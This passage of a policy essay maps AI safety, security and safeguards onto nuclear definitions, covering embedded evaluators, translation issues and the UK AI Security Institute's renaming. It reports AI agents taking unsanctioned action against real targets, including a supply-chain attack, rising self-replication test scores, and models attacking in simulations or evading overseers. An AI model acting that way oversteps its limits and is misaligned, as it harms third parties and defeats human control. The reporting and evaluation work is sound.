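| A state secretly trains a model beyond an agreed limit | Nuclear safeguards | No established term | No clear place |

The wrong dose remains a safety problem because nobody intends to harm the patient, and the theft of the weights remains a security problem because the thief attacks something that belongs to the developer. Under the IAEA's tests, the theft would become a safeguards problem if the thief were the developer's own government, taking the weights for a purpose it had promised other countries it would give up. That would resemble the diversion of nuclear material.

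Jailbreaks are classified the least consistently. They are a security problem by the IAEA's test of intent and a safety problem by Khlaaf's definition, while developers classify them according to the measures used against them. Qi and colleagues distinguish between the system and the world as Khlaaf does, but they count the guardrail as part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the resulting advice is useless. This matters in practice because critics often dismiss jailbreaks because they consider a chatbot's bomb instructions naive. Qi and colleagues reply that studying the guardrail in its own right prepares researchers to control more powerful models, whose potential for harm is likely to grow.

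The IAEA's definitions assume that only people commit intentional acts, so an AI model's disobedience counts as an unintended event and therefore as a safety matter. Qi and colleagues also place uncontrolled AI under safety. But a model that evades its overseers behaves rather like an employee who abuses legitimate access, whom the IAEA treats as a security threat. AI developers avoid choosing between safety and security by using separate terms, such as alignment.

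If a state secretly trains a model in breach of a promise to other states, only the IAEA's scheme has a category for the violation, under safeguards. The training may involve no malfunction, and nobody has attacked or stolen the model. Neither the developers' vocabulary nor a division into safety and security has a category for a broken promise between states. Anyone who wants only two terms for AI has to explain where this case belongs, or argue that governments will never agree on limits that need checking.

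### Evaluators inside AI companies

Independent evaluators who work inside AI companies are now the closest AI counterpart to nuclear safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what outsiders know. It requires evaluators to be independent, so they cannot hold shares in the company. In the same announcement, Anthropic writes that more powerful models have required "stronger safeguards", using "safeguards" in the developers' sense.

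The reason for placing evaluators inside AI companies resembles a lesson the IAEA learned in the 1990s, when checking declared sites failed to reveal undeclared activities elsewhere. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders used to examine mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Serious loss of control could occur earlier, while the company is using an unreleased model internally. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover.

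In other respects the arrangements differ from IAEA inspections. The companies chose to admit the evaluators. Anthropic links the access to its own commitment and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's similar programme, which he said nobody was forcing the company to run, but found it fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

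The terms of outside evaluators' access to OpenAI are certainly limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Their access has a defined scope, though they may publicly explain the conditions and limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's listed protocols include procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication.

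Publication is the other weak point. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR's six evaluators publish. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

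The IAEA also keeps states' declarations confidential, so confidentiality alone doesn't distinguish METR's evaluations from nuclear safeguards. But METR's readers have to rely on its judgement without seeing most of the evidence, and METR has no body like the IAEA's Board of Governors to act on its findings.

The most basic difference is who is examined. METR and Apollo Research examine companies, including the companies' safeguards against misuse. They have no mandate to establish whether a government has taken over a model or is training one at an undeclared site. Even if access were compulsory and reports were unredacted, the arrangement would amount to strong domestic regulation of AI companies and would give one country no assurance about another.

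### One word for safety and security in Chinese and Russian

Translation would also complicate an international agreement. Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost* can each mean both safety and security. Qi and colleagues draw on co-author Jeffrey Ding's research into US nuclear cooperation with other countries. The United States often found it easier to share safety technology than security technology, because explaining how it guarded its own weapons or facilities could reveal their weak points. Negotiators therefore had to specify which kind of help they meant, especially in a language with one word for both.

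The same could happen with AI. A US delegation might propose cooperation on "AI safety" and intend the term to include defences against hackers. Its counterparts might be surprised to find security on the agenda, because they are used to separate talks on the two subjects in other fields. Conversely, an English reader might take a text that promises to share methods of *anquan* to cover accident prevention, while a Chinese reader might take it to cover the protection of model weights too.

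In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), Xingyu Zhao (2026) of Wuhan University proposes that Chinese computer science and engineering keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. *Anbao* already refers to the protection of people and institutions, as in the name of a security liaison arrangement between China and Peru. Zhao rejects *anfang* as the word for security because people associate it with burglar alarms and video surveillance, which makes it too narrow for cryptography or the protection of model weights.

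Zhao gives an example of what reviewers can miss when they use the single word. A manufacturer claims that its automated car has a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes the car's perception settings. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the manufacturer's list of hazards is complete but not ask for evidence about the update system.

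Zhao accepts the strongest objection, that Chinese laws and standards already use *anquan* for network, information and data security. He would keep those official names and introduce *anbao* in new papers, textbooks and engineering documents, with the English word beside it at first. Diplomats would still see the old term in official texts for years, even if engineers adopted *anbao*. Zhao's glossary also has no entry for nuclear safeguards, so it would not help negotiators who wanted to verify a limit on training. Qi and colleagues recommend that the parties state which safety and security objectives their talks cover and whether they are using the two words as nuclear negotiators do.

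## The renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The minister responsible said the work would stay the same, while some critics expected it to narrow. The institute published plans and research before and after the change, so readers can compare them to see whether the work changed.

### The two words in 2023

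The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 around the research team of its Frontier AI Taskforce. The government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* had acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave working definitions of AI safety and AI security. AI safety meant understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental" and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. Like Khlaaf's definitions, these make a terrorist's use of a chatbot a safety problem and the theft of the chatbot's weights a security problem.

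The institute's remit included both, and its early evaluations were to cover four areas. The first was "dual-use" capabilities, which could help people carry out cyberattacks or obtain weapons. The second was AI's effect on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms and damage to trust in institutions. The third was weaknesses in misuse safeguards and in the protection of model weights. The fourth was abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators. The government said the institute would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, so even as the AI Safety Institute it did not offer the assurance that people expect from a nuclear safety regulator.

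### The announcement and Kyle's explanation

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It argued that the change would raise public confidence in AI, which would encourage people to use it and so help the economy grow.

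A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

All the risks in the press release are harms that people do with AI, which the 2023 document had classed as safety. "Security" in the new name therefore meant mainly national security and protection from crime, rather than the protection of AI systems from attack. This helps explain how Kyle could promise that the institute's work "won't change" while replacing "Safety" in its name. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security "from the start".

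Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which listed bias and discrimination among the things to evaluate. Kyle said that other parts of his department dealt with these issues, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work against bias. In a letter sent the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change met public expectations of such an organisation. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed".

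In both texts, Kyle cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, a point missing from the Munich press release. He presented this as a future risk but told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with it.

### How outsiders read the change

On the day of the Munich announcement, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which called the change a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The center noted that every risk on the government's list had a clear perpetrator, and it worried about harm that had none, such as a malfunctioning model in a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market. It argued that attending only to misuse was like worrying about who was flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the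 aeroplane was safe. The center did not mind if the United States copied the name, as long as the US institute kept working on both misuse and technical failures.

Khlaaf, responding for the AI Now Institute, was more concerned about the quality of the scrutiny. She took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She welcomed the prospect of research into the risks, but warned that piecemeal testing "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted independent safety-critical evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release, although it was mainly about public services and economic growth.

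According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, experts agreed that AI security meant protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data, but disagreed about how much "safety" covered. Their definition of security matches the one from 2023, not the one in the institute's new name. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, feared that people would see safety as a censorship issue. He also doubted that renaming would change much, since he considered earlier efforts "largely ineffective anyway". Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne said some safety work, such as preventing AI-generated child abuse images, appeared to be continuing in Britain.

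The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, interprets the renaming in the opposite way to the Center for AI Policy. It says the new name reflected a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security, although the institute's founding document had already included both.

### What the institute did afterwards

The institute's work on misuse grew, mainly by taking in ordinary crime. The institute had been testing models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities since at least May 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists criminal misuse as a separate research area. To test whether models would assist criminals, researchers wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to build a large collection, and put them to several models. Another model graded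 each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test covered only single text requests and measured how readily the models complied, so it could not show how much a real criminal would gain.

The AI Security Institute's dated list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows later projects on fraud, cybercrime and child sexual abuse material. Its cyber testing also expanded from individual tasks to simulated attacks with many steps. In March 2025 the institute launched a Challenge Fund. The trade association techUK (2025) says the fund supports research into testing how well AI systems resist misuse.

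**Loss of control.** The Center for AI Policy's prediction did not come true here. The institute had planned research on loss of control in August 2024, and it did much more after the renaming. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models can copy themselves without human help. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

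The institute also funded research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which had chosen 60 projects by February 2026. Total funding, including partners' contributions, had by then reached £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, written by the project's staff, describes misaligned AI as a source of "safety and security risks" and asks how to prevent AI systems from endangering "our collective security". The institute could fund alignment research under its new name by describing misalignment as a security risk.

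In 2026, the institute was running a routine cyber evaluation to test for misuse when it lost control of its AI agents, which took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or services they rely on.

**Social harms.** The institute dropped bias from its stated priorities, and its 2025 agenda has no research area for it, but other social research continued or grew. The agenda includes human influence, which the institute had studied before the renaming, and a new area called "societal resilience". Researchers later studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how models persuade people, and why they flatter users. In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for research on systemic safety, from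 a competition it had opened before the renaming. Each grant was capped at £200,000, so together they could have cost at most £4 million, far less than the Alignment Project.

The clearest loss is a written commitment on bias, but it is less clear how much research on the subject the institute gave up. No title or summary in its list of posts since February 2024 mentions bias, before or after the renaming. A study could cover the subject without mentioning it there, but the list gives some support to Kyle's claim that the team's work had never centred on bias.

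The societal resilience programme also addresses part of the Center for AI Policy's criticism. Its planned subjects include unreliable AI outputs that endanger health, AI built into critical infrastructure, and market instability caused by interacting AI agents, all of which can cause harm without anyone intending it.

Khlaaf's concern is harder to settle. The institute's list of posts contains no evaluation of a military system, but the institute keeps some of its methods and objectives secret. It is also not insulated from industry. The AI Security Institute's *About* describes "close collaborations with AI companies" that give it privileged access. The institute has nevertheless published unwelcome results, including a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

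The new name can't explain all of these changes. The institute grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff, and AI models became far better at acting on their own. The institute would probably have expanded its work on loss of control under either name.

### Loss of control becomes a security matter

In July 2026 the government decided to break up the science and technology ministry, as reported in MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. On 12 October, ministers proposed to address loss of control over AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They also wanted to find ways to report near misses.

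The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

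The prime minister responded by calling for international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the G20's agenda and asked the institute to publish details of new international standards. The government had removed "Safety" from the institute's name less than two years earlier, but was now using the word again for the risk that most worried it.

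### The institute's tasks by the nuclear definitions

The table sorts the institute's work by the IAEA's test of intent, again by analogy.

| Task | Nuclear category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether models help with weapons, cyberattacks or fraud | Security | A person intends a criminal act |
| Trying to break misuse safeguards | Security | The barrier exists to stop a deliberate attempt |
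| Research on alignment and control | Safety | No person intends the model's harmful behaviour |
| Studying unreliable AI in critical services | Safety | The harm comes from a malfunction |
| Studying job losses or emotional attachment to chatbots | Neither | Nothing need malfunction, and nobody need break a rule |

The new name therefore suits about half of the institute's work. "Safety" would have covered more of it, since nuclear safety also covers sabotage. The institute also uses methods from safety engineering. Its researchers map the risks of autonomous systems with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. They credit the nuclear and aviation industries as sources of such techniques. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published after the renaming, still uses a safety case to argue that a developer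 could keep the risk of misuse below a level set in advance.

Whether bias is a safety problem depends on which AI harms correspond to radiation, the harm that nuclear safety addresses. If physical injury counts, a hospital model that underestimates the symptoms of one ethnic group is a safety problem, even though nobody meant to discriminate. A model that only describes one group less favourably would probably not be. By excluding all bias, the government excluded some problems that a safety engineer would want to examine.

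None of the institute's tasks amounts to safeguards in the nuclear sense. In July 2026, the institute and its US counterpart published an assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They measured what the model could do, and China had made no promise for them to verify.

### The American institute and the international network

The US government used neither "safety" nor "security" in its institute's new name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security". The center would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries'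 AI systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not mention risks from models acting outside human control.

Commentators disagreed about this change too. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The center's official list of tasks supports both readings, since it kept its testing role and gained a duty to promote American industry.

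The international network of institutes also changed its name. At its launch in San Francisco, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

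The network's new name describes what its members do, but not which harms they are trying to prevent. Several members still use the older vocabulary. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security among its contributors. The network's first guidance document, completed around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities. This advice applies to testing for both misuse and malfunctions.
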